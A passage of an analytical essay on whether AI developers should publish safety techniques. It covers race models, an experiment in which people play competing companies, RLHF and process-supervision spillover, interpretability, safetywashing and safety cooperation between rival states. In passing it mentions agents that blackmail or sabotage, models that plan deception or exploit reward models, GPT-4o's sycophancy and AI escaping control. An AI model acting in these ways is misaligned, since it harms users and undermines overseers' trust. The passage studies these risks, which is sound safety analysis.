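Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development, α is how strongly a company's own capability raises its profits, and β is how strongly a rival's capability reduces them. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the companies can't sustain permanent pacing. When it is above the upper cutoff, constant racing is no longer stable. In between, the companies could settle into either pacing or racing.

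Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, both racing and pacing are possible. If shared research speeds up safety progress and raises g to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and constant racing is no longer stable. But if shared research reduces the hazard to 0.4 and leaves g at 0.5, permanent pacing becomes impossible. The outcomes differ because developers give up less by pacing when safety progress is faster, while a lower hazard makes it less dangerous to go too far.

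A training method that works on more capable models probably does more to raise the threshold, while better emergency procedures for a model that has escaped control do more to reduce the hazard above it. Many techniques would do both, so it may be hard to predict which effect will dominate. A single publication would raise the threshold only once. The companies would race up to the new level and then slow down again, so keeping g high would take a steady supply of shared research.

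### Who benefits from cheaper safety

A developer that spends less on discovering safety techniques has money and computing power left over, which it can use for safety or for performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied this choice by changing the price of computing in the spending model described earlier. Two equations give the results of each developer's spending:

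odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (safety computing)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

performance = B × (performance computing)^β

A is the productivity of safety work, and B is the productivity of work on performance. θ represents the safety tax by measuring how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. The exponents α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves safety and performance, respectively, so they have a different meaning here than in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

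For identical developers, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a developer doubles the computing it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%. If θ is 2, they fall by 29%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Simply saving developers money is therefore a risky way to make AI safer when the safety tax is high.

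A shared technique should save money and, in this model, also raise A, or reduce θ if it made stronger models easier to keep safe. The equations imply that two equal developers respond to a higher A by spending less on safety, but not by enough to cancel the benefit. If their systems are already very safe and α is 0.5, doubling A multiplies each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by about 1.6 instead of 2. The developers don't cut safety spending further because they compete for a fixed prize, which limits how much either can gain from more performance.

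Jensen and colleagues also considered the case where only one developer gets cheaper computing. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to take care. A small subsidy can increase the risk. Helping a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually reduces the risk, but helping one that is only somewhat more worried often increases it. Giving a developer computing is more dangerous in this respect than giving it a safety technique, since it can use all of the computing for performance.

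Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model a technology race in which the loser can cause a disaster as well as the winner. The larger the loser's share of the risk, the less the likely winner gains from taking care, much as a country gains little from cutting its carbon emissions if others don't. The laggard takes somewhat more care, because its choices matter even if it loses, but not enough to offset the leader's reduced care. The paper's summary therefore suggests paying more attention to the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

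A leader that is also the best at safety would have little to learn from shared techniques. But the company with the strongest models may not have the best techniques for every problem, and universities and smaller companies make useful discoveries too. Open publication would reach the leader automatically, while an arrangement designed only to help laggards might not. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one theoretical model, including their own.

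The number of competitors also affects what companies do with the savings. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the extra resources can still improve safety when there are few competitors, because each company has room to pursue both speed and safety.

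With more competitors, the effect on risk can reverse. Above a certain number, companies race even though they expect the result to be bad for them on average, because a catastrophe caused by someone else would hurt them anyway. In the first worked example, sharing saved a rival $90m. If these economists are right, that money is more likely to be spent on speed in an industry with ten frontier developers than in one with three. Since open publication may help new companies enter, its effect on the number of competitors could matter more than the savings.

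### What people did in a race experiment

Economic models assume that players calculate their best choices, but people often don't. In the July 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han asked people to act as competing technology companies. Their analysis covers 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each pair played a Safe-or-Unsafe race like the one described earlier, and each participant could see what the other had done so far.

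In every round, choosing Unsafe earned 1.4 units more than choosing Safe, and the prize for finishing ahead was 100 units. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the game. The researchers set the maximum chance of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum chance, which was 45% in the riskiest group and 30% in the middle one.

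Lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 60% is a little like giving both companies a better safety technique. If people compensated strongly for lower risk, they should have chosen Unsafe more often at 60%. They chose it about equally often in both groups, which is mild evidence against strong compensation. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance and expected a difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

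The group with a 10% maximum risk makes the overall result less clear. The researchers added it later because their theory predicted larger differences at low risk. Participants in this group seemed to choose Unsafe more often, but the difference was not statistically significant in the analysis of later rounds. People may ignore moderate changes in risk but respond when the risk becomes very small.

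Their opponent's last choice influenced participants most. When participants were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, their odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. A shared technique might therefore persuade one company to take more care, and its rivals might then follow.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both participants chose Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left participants' first-round choices out of the calculation. The effect also depended on what the participant did in the previous round. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned comparisons failed, so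 another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

The experiment did not test sharing, because nobody received a technique that made Safe development cheaper or faster. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the results can't show how much of the Unsafe behaviour came from competition. A setback harmed only the person who took the risk, whereas a serious AI accident would also harm rivals and the public. A more direct test would let some pairs move faster when they chose Safe, then compare them with the other pairs on how often they chose Safe and how much total risk they took.

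### When sharing lowers risk

Sharing is most likely to lower risk when a technique protects systems that developers would deploy anyway. Anthropic's ethical-advice data is a fairly good example. Companies already sell agents that read email and write code, so an easy way to make these agents less likely to blackmail people or sabotage work should mostly make existing products safer. The benefit of sharing a technique for controlling the strongest unreleased models is less clear, because it would protect the companies that already use such models internally but might also convince one of them that a dangerous model was ready for release.

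Large improvements are safer to share than small ones in both the single-developer model with a limit and the model of a race between states. Nobody knows how close AI companies are to the points where their behaviour would change, so researchers can't use these models to conclude that a particular technique should stay private. Withholding it would leave today's users less protected in order to prevent extra risk-taking that might never happen. That is a good argument for publishing most techniques, together with clear evidence of where they fail so that other companies don't overrate them.

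The case for sharing would be much stronger if something else limited how fast companies could go. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* makes a similar point, that technical safety research may not be enough unless people also think about how to deploy and govern it. In Gan's model, if every company spent 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5% but continued to race, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same spending and a common rule on the pace of capability research, it would be 4%.

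Most of the reduction in risk in that example comes from the rule, since the risk would be only 6% even if safety spending stayed at 5%. But the rule also keeps companies from using most of the benefit of better safety research to go faster. Under existing antitrust law, American companies can share techniques much more easily than they can agree on such a rule.

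## Whether published safety work speeds rivals up

In the race models, a better safety technique changes only how dangerous AI is, and developers then decide how much risk to take. Many real techniques also make the AI more capable. Unlike risk compensation, this capability spillover doesn't depend on anyone choosing to take more risk. If a published method makes a rival's AI better at programming, the rival gains a stronger system without becoming any less careful.

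Spillover can also work through money. A method that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use may give it no new abilities, but it brings in customers and investors, whose money buys computing power for the next model. This route is harder to trace and is central to the longest-running argument about spillover.

### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Critics of RLHF argue that it made chatbots good enough to sell, that ChatGPT's success drew in investment, that the investment brought dangerous AI closer, and that nobody else would have done the work as soon. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). His main opponent in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the discussion site where the post appeared.

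Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In his view, ChatGPT became popular because it was free and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Habryka replied that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. This overstates RLHF's role, since OpenAI had also improved the underlying model.

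Two of OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison between RLHF and imitation. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so the improvement may not all be due to RLHF.

Average quality may be the wrong comparison, though, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries mostly about its bad answers. One commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones. Habryka's example was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for its hostility to users. Relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, he concluded that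 the next best method produced a product nobody could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

Sydney is too poorly documented to tell us much about whether imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. But developers kept spending heavily on human comparisons for years afterwards, which would be strange if it did, so Christiano probably underestimated the commercial value of RLHF.

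The two disagreed less about investment. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10bn of spending on AI, out of a total of $200bn to $500bn in 2023. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5%, but thought it would make little difference to when powerful AI arrived.

| What might have sped up AI | Who estimated it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
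| A 2–5% increase in total AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought this money would go more directly into building AGI, which he guessed made each dollar three to five times as harmful as other AI spending. He also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half, which would still put his upper figure for ChatGPT as a whole under six months.

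All of these numbers are guesses, and Christiano called his own estimate of a few days a wild guess. They also leave out Habryka's main worry apart from speed, that ChatGPT would draw Google and Microsoft into a race. He considered both companies much less careful than the laboratories then in the lead. An additional competitor may stay in the race for decades, whereas an acceleration of a few weeks is a one-off loss.

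### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano was sure that somebody would eventually have developed RLHF for language models. He named as a candidate John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT. Habryka wasn't persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if colleagues had argued that it would speed up AI. Habryka added that when ChatGPT came out, the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. More than five years had passed since the 2017 paper, so rivals were apparently not rushing to adopt the technique.

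A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* tried to turn Christiano's argument against him, saying that the work achieved nothing for safety if others would have done it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research mainly makes things happen sooner, and that people have to weigh the harm against the benefit instead of stopping once they find some harm. The commenter was right, however, that the argument reduces the benefit as well as the harm. If RLHF would have arrived two years later without Christiano, he can take credit for only two years of its benefits.

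Christiano thought the main benefit of work on RLHF was to later alignment research. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also train a model on expensive human judgements, so researchers needed a working version of the simple method first. He also thought it would be easier to persuade people to work on RLHF's failures once they could see them. Later events partly support him, since constitutional training starts from a model that RLHF has made helpful and keeps most of the RLHF process.

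But he conceded that his timing was poor. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on fairly small models, but the models needed to be about 100 times larger than he thought. Researchers could have spent those years on methods that suited small models and left RLHF until it was needed. He found this argument more convincing than any about ChatGPT.

Christiano also argued, about safety work in general, that if researchers avoid making AI useful, people will underestimate it for longer and then invest suddenly when they discover their mistake. He would prefer powerful AI to arrive when training a model already costs $10bn, because there is less room to speed up from there than from $1bn. He also expected most useful safety work to happen on systems close to the dangerous ones, so less of it would get done if that period were short. His argument depends on money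 being what limits AI progress. Another commenter pointed out that the extra time would help developers who spent it preparing or agreeing to go slowly.

Most of the dispute concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI could have launched without publishing anything about RLHF. The publications had a narrower effect that is easier to see, which was to help Meta build Llama 2, released about eight months after ChatGPT. Meta would surely have built some chatbot without them, but probably a later or worse one. The same papers therefore made Meta both a safer developer and a stronger competitor.

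The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks the speed-up matters more than these estimates suggest, because AI could be catastrophic even if it never escapes human control. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that superintelligent AI would make terrible weapons easier to develop, whoever instructed it. On this view, alignment work that makes AI more useful brings the danger sooner without doing much to prevent it. Nielsen adds that techniques for building safe models are easily repurposed to build less safe ones. That is true of RLHF, which can train a model to satisfy almost anyone. It is less of a problem when the technique trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, because someone who wants help with a weapon has no use for that training.

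### Process supervision

A language model can get the right answer to a mathematics problem by faulty reasoning. Outcome supervision rewards it anyway, because the reward depends only on the answer, whereas process supervision rewards or penalises each step. The safety argument for process supervision is that it teaches the model to reason in ways people have approved and can follow, and gives less reward for tricks that merely produce good results.

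In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared outcome supervision with process supervision at OpenAI. In one of their problems, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than three times the numerator x, and the fraction equals 2/5. The correct solution expands 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 14, so x is 14. Suppose a model forgets to double the 7, writes 5x = 6x − 7, and answers 7. Outcome supervision gives the reward model only a label marking the solution as wrong, while process supervision also identifies the step where it went wrong.

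Contractors labelled the steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4, and in most of the work they stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mainly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. Smaller experiments suggested that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and OpenAI released it with the paper.

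The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps that are each 98% likely to be correct scores 82%. If one of the ten is 10% likely to be correct instead, the score falls to 8%.

The researchers used the reward model to choose the best of many attempts at each problem. On 500 problems from a standard mathematics test, its choices were correct 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams that GPT-4 could not have seen, they were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for outcome supervision and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The comparison between the two reward models was uneven because they were trained on different solutions, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both on the same solutions.

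Lightman and colleagues say that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, and they hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. However, they measured only the gain in capability, by counting correct answers. They gave reasons to expect safer models but did not test for safety, and they did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

### Did it lead to reasoning models?

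Reasoning models arrived in 2024 with OpenAI's o1. OpenAI lists four of the process supervision paper's ten authors, including Hunter Lightman, among o1's foundational contributors. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* describes Lightman's team, MathGen, as instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models. Alex Wei, who worked on the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, told Scientific American that he was on the same team (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*).

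This shows only that the same people worked on both methods, not that one led to the other. In a 2023 talk for OpenAI, Lightman said that MathGen was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. A team with that aim would probably have built reasoning models even if process supervision had not worked. The aim also makes it doubtful that process supervision was safety work, and it may be fairer to call it capability research with a plausible safety benefit.

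The best evidence on rivals comes from DeepSeek's account of how it built its R1 reasoning model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek tried reward models that judge each step and gave up on them early. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. They also found that the model learned to exploit the reward model, which would have needed constant retraining.

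DeepSeek instead trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format, which is closer to outcome supervision. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the training took about 198 hours on 512 chips. A rival could therefore get strong reasoning fairly quickly without any of OpenAI's 800,000 labels.

Researchers have kept looking for ways to use step-by-step rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) describes them as helpful for working out which steps deserve credit but risky as the main reward, because a model can exploit their errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a model trained only to predict whether a solution is correct can also get better at checking individual steps. If that works widely, developers may not need to buy human labels for each step.

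OpenAI has not published o1's full training method, which may have included process supervision. If so, the spillover happened inside the company that invented the technique, and publication had little to do with it. The paper could still have encouraged rivals to work on reasoning in general, but they don't seem to have needed the technique it described.

### Publishing interpretability research

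Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. A developer that could read a model's internal workings might catch it planning to deceive people, even if its answers looked fine. But understanding how a model works also makes it easier to improve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists better ways to train and run models among the field's possible uses.

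In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argue that alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, who can't build on work they haven't seen. Publication also attracts newcomers and academics, exposes mistakes, and makes researchers check their results more carefully.

However, they also describe several ways a result could help build stronger models. It could directly improve a model, though they knew of no case in which trying to make a network easier to understand had also made it more capable. It could also give someone else an idea, or become a tool that lets engineers see what a model has learned and fix it faster. They also worry that developers would train their models against published methods for detecting deception, which is the same problem as training to pass a public safety test.

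The best-known example of a borrowed idea concerns induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic found inside language models. An induction head helps a model continue a pattern. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in a text and the model now reads "Mrs" again, the induction head uses the earlier "Mrs" to make "Dalloway" more likely to come next. The designers of H3, a new type of language model, drew on this work so that H3 could do something similar without relying mainly on attention, the part of a standard model that compares each word with the others. Attention needs much more computation in long texts because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The designers of Hyena, a successor to H3, also credited the induction-heads paper.

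A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, argued that ideas inspired by interpretability have not mattered much. The commenter knew of none that had contributed to the best models or kept its advantage as models grew. But the commenter cautioned that few new ideas of any kind survive in large models, so a short record of failures is weak evidence against a rare success, which could be very important.

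Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, sees more benefits. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he credits interpretability with better image classifiers as early as 2013, improvements to vision models, and helping language models handle much longer texts. However, Potts counts almost any close study of how a network behaves as interpretability, and much of the work he cites had nothing to do with safety. His examples show that understanding networks can make them better, but they are poor evidence of how much safety researchers have helped rivals by publishing.

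Potts is less impressed by the benefits to safety so far. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its answers, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to examine the model's internals. If Potts is right, interpretability has so far done more for capabilities than for safety, though it may not have done much for either.

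A result's value to capability researchers will probably grow with its value for alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan expect the two to be roughly proportional, so the lack of past harm may only mean that interpretability was not yet very good. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers they consulted, thinks that detecting deception might require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. Someone who understood them that well could probably also build much more efficient models. Bushnaq wants researchers to set up trusted private channels before they need them.

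Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is more worried about secrecy and paralysis. He thinks researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone build a stronger model without helping them understand it better, but should not try to trace every indirect effect. If publishing a project would do harm, he would usually prefer that the researcher had chosen a different one. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, agrees on that point and adds that methods that make a network easier to understand often make it worse at its task, which would give competitors little reason to copy them.

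Hobbhahn and Chan suggest matching the audience to the risk. A researcher who finds one more example of a known mechanism can publish it anywhere. A fundamental discovery about how networks store information should first go to a few trusted people, because the researcher can widen the audience later but can't take back a published paper.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Spillover is hard to measure, partly because many safety tests also measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how much the two overlap. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

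They first collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, using a standard statistical method that finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety test, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

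This measure, Spearman's correlation, is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of four models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, it is 80%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. They reversed some scores so that a higher score always means a safer model.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
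|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
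| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the tests in the study were closely tied to capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. However, more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon, so those problems were unlikely to disappear as models improved.

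How a test is scored can matter as much as what it tests. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A reports 50% confidence in every answer and gets half of them right, while model B reports 80% confidence and gets 90% right. A is perfectly calibrated and B is slightly underconfident. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and result, so lower is better. B scores 0.10 and A scores 0.25, despite B's worse calibration, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

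These results come from old models, and the figures would probably differ for current ones. They also don't measure spillover directly. A strong correlation shows that capable models do well on a test, but a technique might still raise the score without making a model more capable. Researchers can check this by training the same model with and without the technique and comparing its safety and general ability. Ren and colleagues note that people often stop making such comparisons once a test becomes popular.

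Their findings help explain why RLHF and process supervision are hard to classify. Both improve scores that people have used to measure alignment, such as whether people prefer a model's answers or whether it solves problems correctly, but customers also pay for those qualities. Ren and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight", which means supervising models more capable than their supervisors, to describe step-by-step feedback that makes models better at mathematics.

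### A test for publication

These cases suggest what a developer should consider before it publishes a safety technique: how much safer it would make the models of developers that adopt it, how much stronger it would make models, how soon someone else would find it, and who could use it. A rough formula combines them:

net benefit = T × (m × S − n × K)

S is the yearly reduction in risk from each of the m developers that use the technique for safety. K is the yearly increase in risk from each of the n developers whose models become more capable. T is how many years earlier the technique arrives because of the publication.

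Suppose each developer that uses a published technique for safety reduces risk by 2 units a year, and each developer that gains capability from it adds 0.5 units. If five developers use it for safety and ten gain capability, publication reduces risk by 10 − 5 = 5 units a year. If only two use it for safety and ten still gain capability, publication increases risk by 1 unit a year. A developer may be able to avoid this increase by sharing the technique only with those likely to use it well.

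T, the time until someone else would have found the technique, changes the size of the result but not whether it is good or bad. If someone else would soon have found the technique anyway, we should expect less harm from publishing it, but also less benefit. The formula is least reliable when an effect outlasts T. For example, publication may bring in a new competitor or start a new line of safety research, and either may continue after everyone has the technique.

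Both S and K should be measured against what developers would otherwise use. RLHF should therefore be compared with training on good examples, which is the comparison Christiano and Habryka were arguing about, rather than with an untrained GPT-3.

Publishing Anthropic's ethical-advice data is unlikely to speed rivals up much. A small amount of it greatly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in tests. The data teaches a model to give thoughtful advice on dilemmas, so it is unlikely to make a rival's model much better at programming or science. Rivals might benefit slightly because more trustworthy agents are easier to sell, but customers would rarely notice the difference. Other developers might have taken a long time to find the same recipe, since it was expensive to discover. Learning how to make a model behave does not help someone who wants a dangerous one. The main uncertainty is whether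 the method works on other companies' models, and publishing it is the best way to find out.

Process supervision would have been a doubtful case in 2023, because the measured gain was in mathematics and the gain in safety was only predicted. Anyone training a reasoning model could have used the labels, whether or not they cared about how the model reasoned. Others were close behind. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had compared process and outcome supervision on easier problems in 2022 and found similar final results. OpenAI could have published its comparison and kept the dataset for researchers who agreed to test whether process supervision made models more honest. DeepSeek's experience suggests that restricting the dataset would not have slowed rivals much, but OpenAI could not have known that when it released the labels.

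## Sharing safety techniques between rival states

When an American company publishes a safety technique, Chinese developers can read it the same day. DeepSeek cited Anthropic's paper when it adapted constitutional training, and other Chinese makers of leading open-weight models, such as Z.ai, have the same access. Anyone can download these companies' models, so the technique may also protect people in countries with no AI developers.

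A closed group such as the Frontier Model Forum can keep its material from Chinese companies, but those companies can read any openly published paper. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than those of any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

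Governments that worry about this could restrict publication, but that would also keep the technique from universities, start-ups and allies. They might not want to keep it from a rival either, because an AI system that escaped its developers' control in one country could do serious damage in others. Nuclear powers faced a similar choice during the Cold War, when a rival's accident could have killed millions of their own people.

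### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1960, members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The early ones were fairly simple electromechanical devices that worked like a combination lock.

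An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been as disastrous for Americans as one of their own, so American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the locks at an arms-control conference in December 1962. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States shared basic designs and asked for nothing in return. It could do this because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

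Later PALs were much harder to share. Engineers built them into a weapon's electronics, and some could disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Explaining such a lock fully meant explaining much of the warhead around it, and might show an enemy how to get past the lock. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had refused to share PALs with China for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. The Bush administration did the same with Pakistan after the September 2001 attacks, although many American experts considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists.

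| Recipient | What the United States shared | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea and basic design of PALs | Details of its own warheads |
| Russia, 1990s | Equipment and training for protecting warheads and nuclear material | Details of its own warheads |
| China, 1990s | Methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear material | PALs |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and radiation detectors | PALs |

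Pakistan suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons. A developer might have the same worry about safety software from a rival state. Publishing the source code would help, since the developer could inspect it.

### When technical cooperation succeeds

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the history of these transfers to explain why some succeed. Political will matters, but Ding also emphasises how complex the technology is. A state can share a simple safety device by describing it, but a complex one also requires unwritten skills, which the recipient can learn only by working closely with experts. This collaboration creates more opportunities to reveal secrets, so it depends on specialists who trust each other and know which subjects to avoid.

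American and Russian weapons scientists had built some of this trust before the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1988 they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and in the 1990s they worked together to protect Russian warheads and nuclear material. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in 1994, but American accusations of Chinese espionage ended them after only a few years.

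The relationship later recovered enough for the two countries to open a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, strategic competition has since derailed official contact. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the lesson that cooperation on AI may depend on experts getting to know each other well before a crisis.

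Constitutional training resembles an early PAL, because a written description was enough for a Stanford researcher to reproduce it without Anthropic's help. Anthropic's later ethical-advice training is a less clear case, since Kutasov and colleagues warned that details they had not recorded might matter. The systems that monitor a company's strongest internal models are probably more like a late PAL, because a full explanation would reveal how the company trains and runs those models. If Ding is right, rivals can share techniques that resemble early PALs through papers alone, but sharing monitoring systems would require trust that American and Chinese developers mostly don't have.

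Unlike PALs, which don't make a bomb more powerful, some AI safety techniques also improve the product. RLHF, for example, made language models much more useful. RAND therefore warns that the United States should avoid advancing China's AI capabilities when it helps make Chinese AI safer, and suggests that risk-management procedures and incident reporting may be safer subjects than technical work.

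### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leading state could also ask for something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up trying to build the most powerful technology, in a preliminary draft titled *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons with it.

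In the model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI. Research costs a state 1 unit per period and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and leaves the winner better off and the loser worse off from then on. Ordinary discoveries are useful too, and a state gains more from one that its rival doesn't have.

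Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader keeps a discovery to itself or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on. The threat of a race makes the pact self-enforcing, which matters because no court can force a powerful state to keep its word.

Both sides can gain from the arrangement. The laggard receives knowledge without paying for the research, and the leader no longer has to worry about losing. Accidents are also rarer, because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested.

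The pact can still fail if the gap is too small or too large. In one of the paper's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 units per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. Winning is worth 1 unit per period and losing is worth −4.

| Leader's advantage | Laggard | Leader | Result |
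|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Would rather race | Would share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Accepts the pact | Shares | Pact |
| 3 or more | Would accept the pact | Would rather not share | Race |

In the example, doing its own research would cost the laggard 1.25 units per period, including the accidents it caused, and would yield only slightly more discoveries than it would get free under the pact. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if the laggard has a good chance of winning, as it does when it is one discovery behind.

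The leader gains about 8.6 units over time by withholding one discovery. If it were so far ahead that it couldn't lose, the race that followed would reduce its payoff by only about 6.4 units, so it would break the pact. When the laggard is close, the leader also risks losing the race, and this added risk is enough to make it share.

Lower stakes can make cooperation harder. If the harm from losing is 1 unit per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader has too little to fear from a race and never shares. If ordinary discoveries have low value, a laggard that falls far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If their value is very high, no gap allows a pact.

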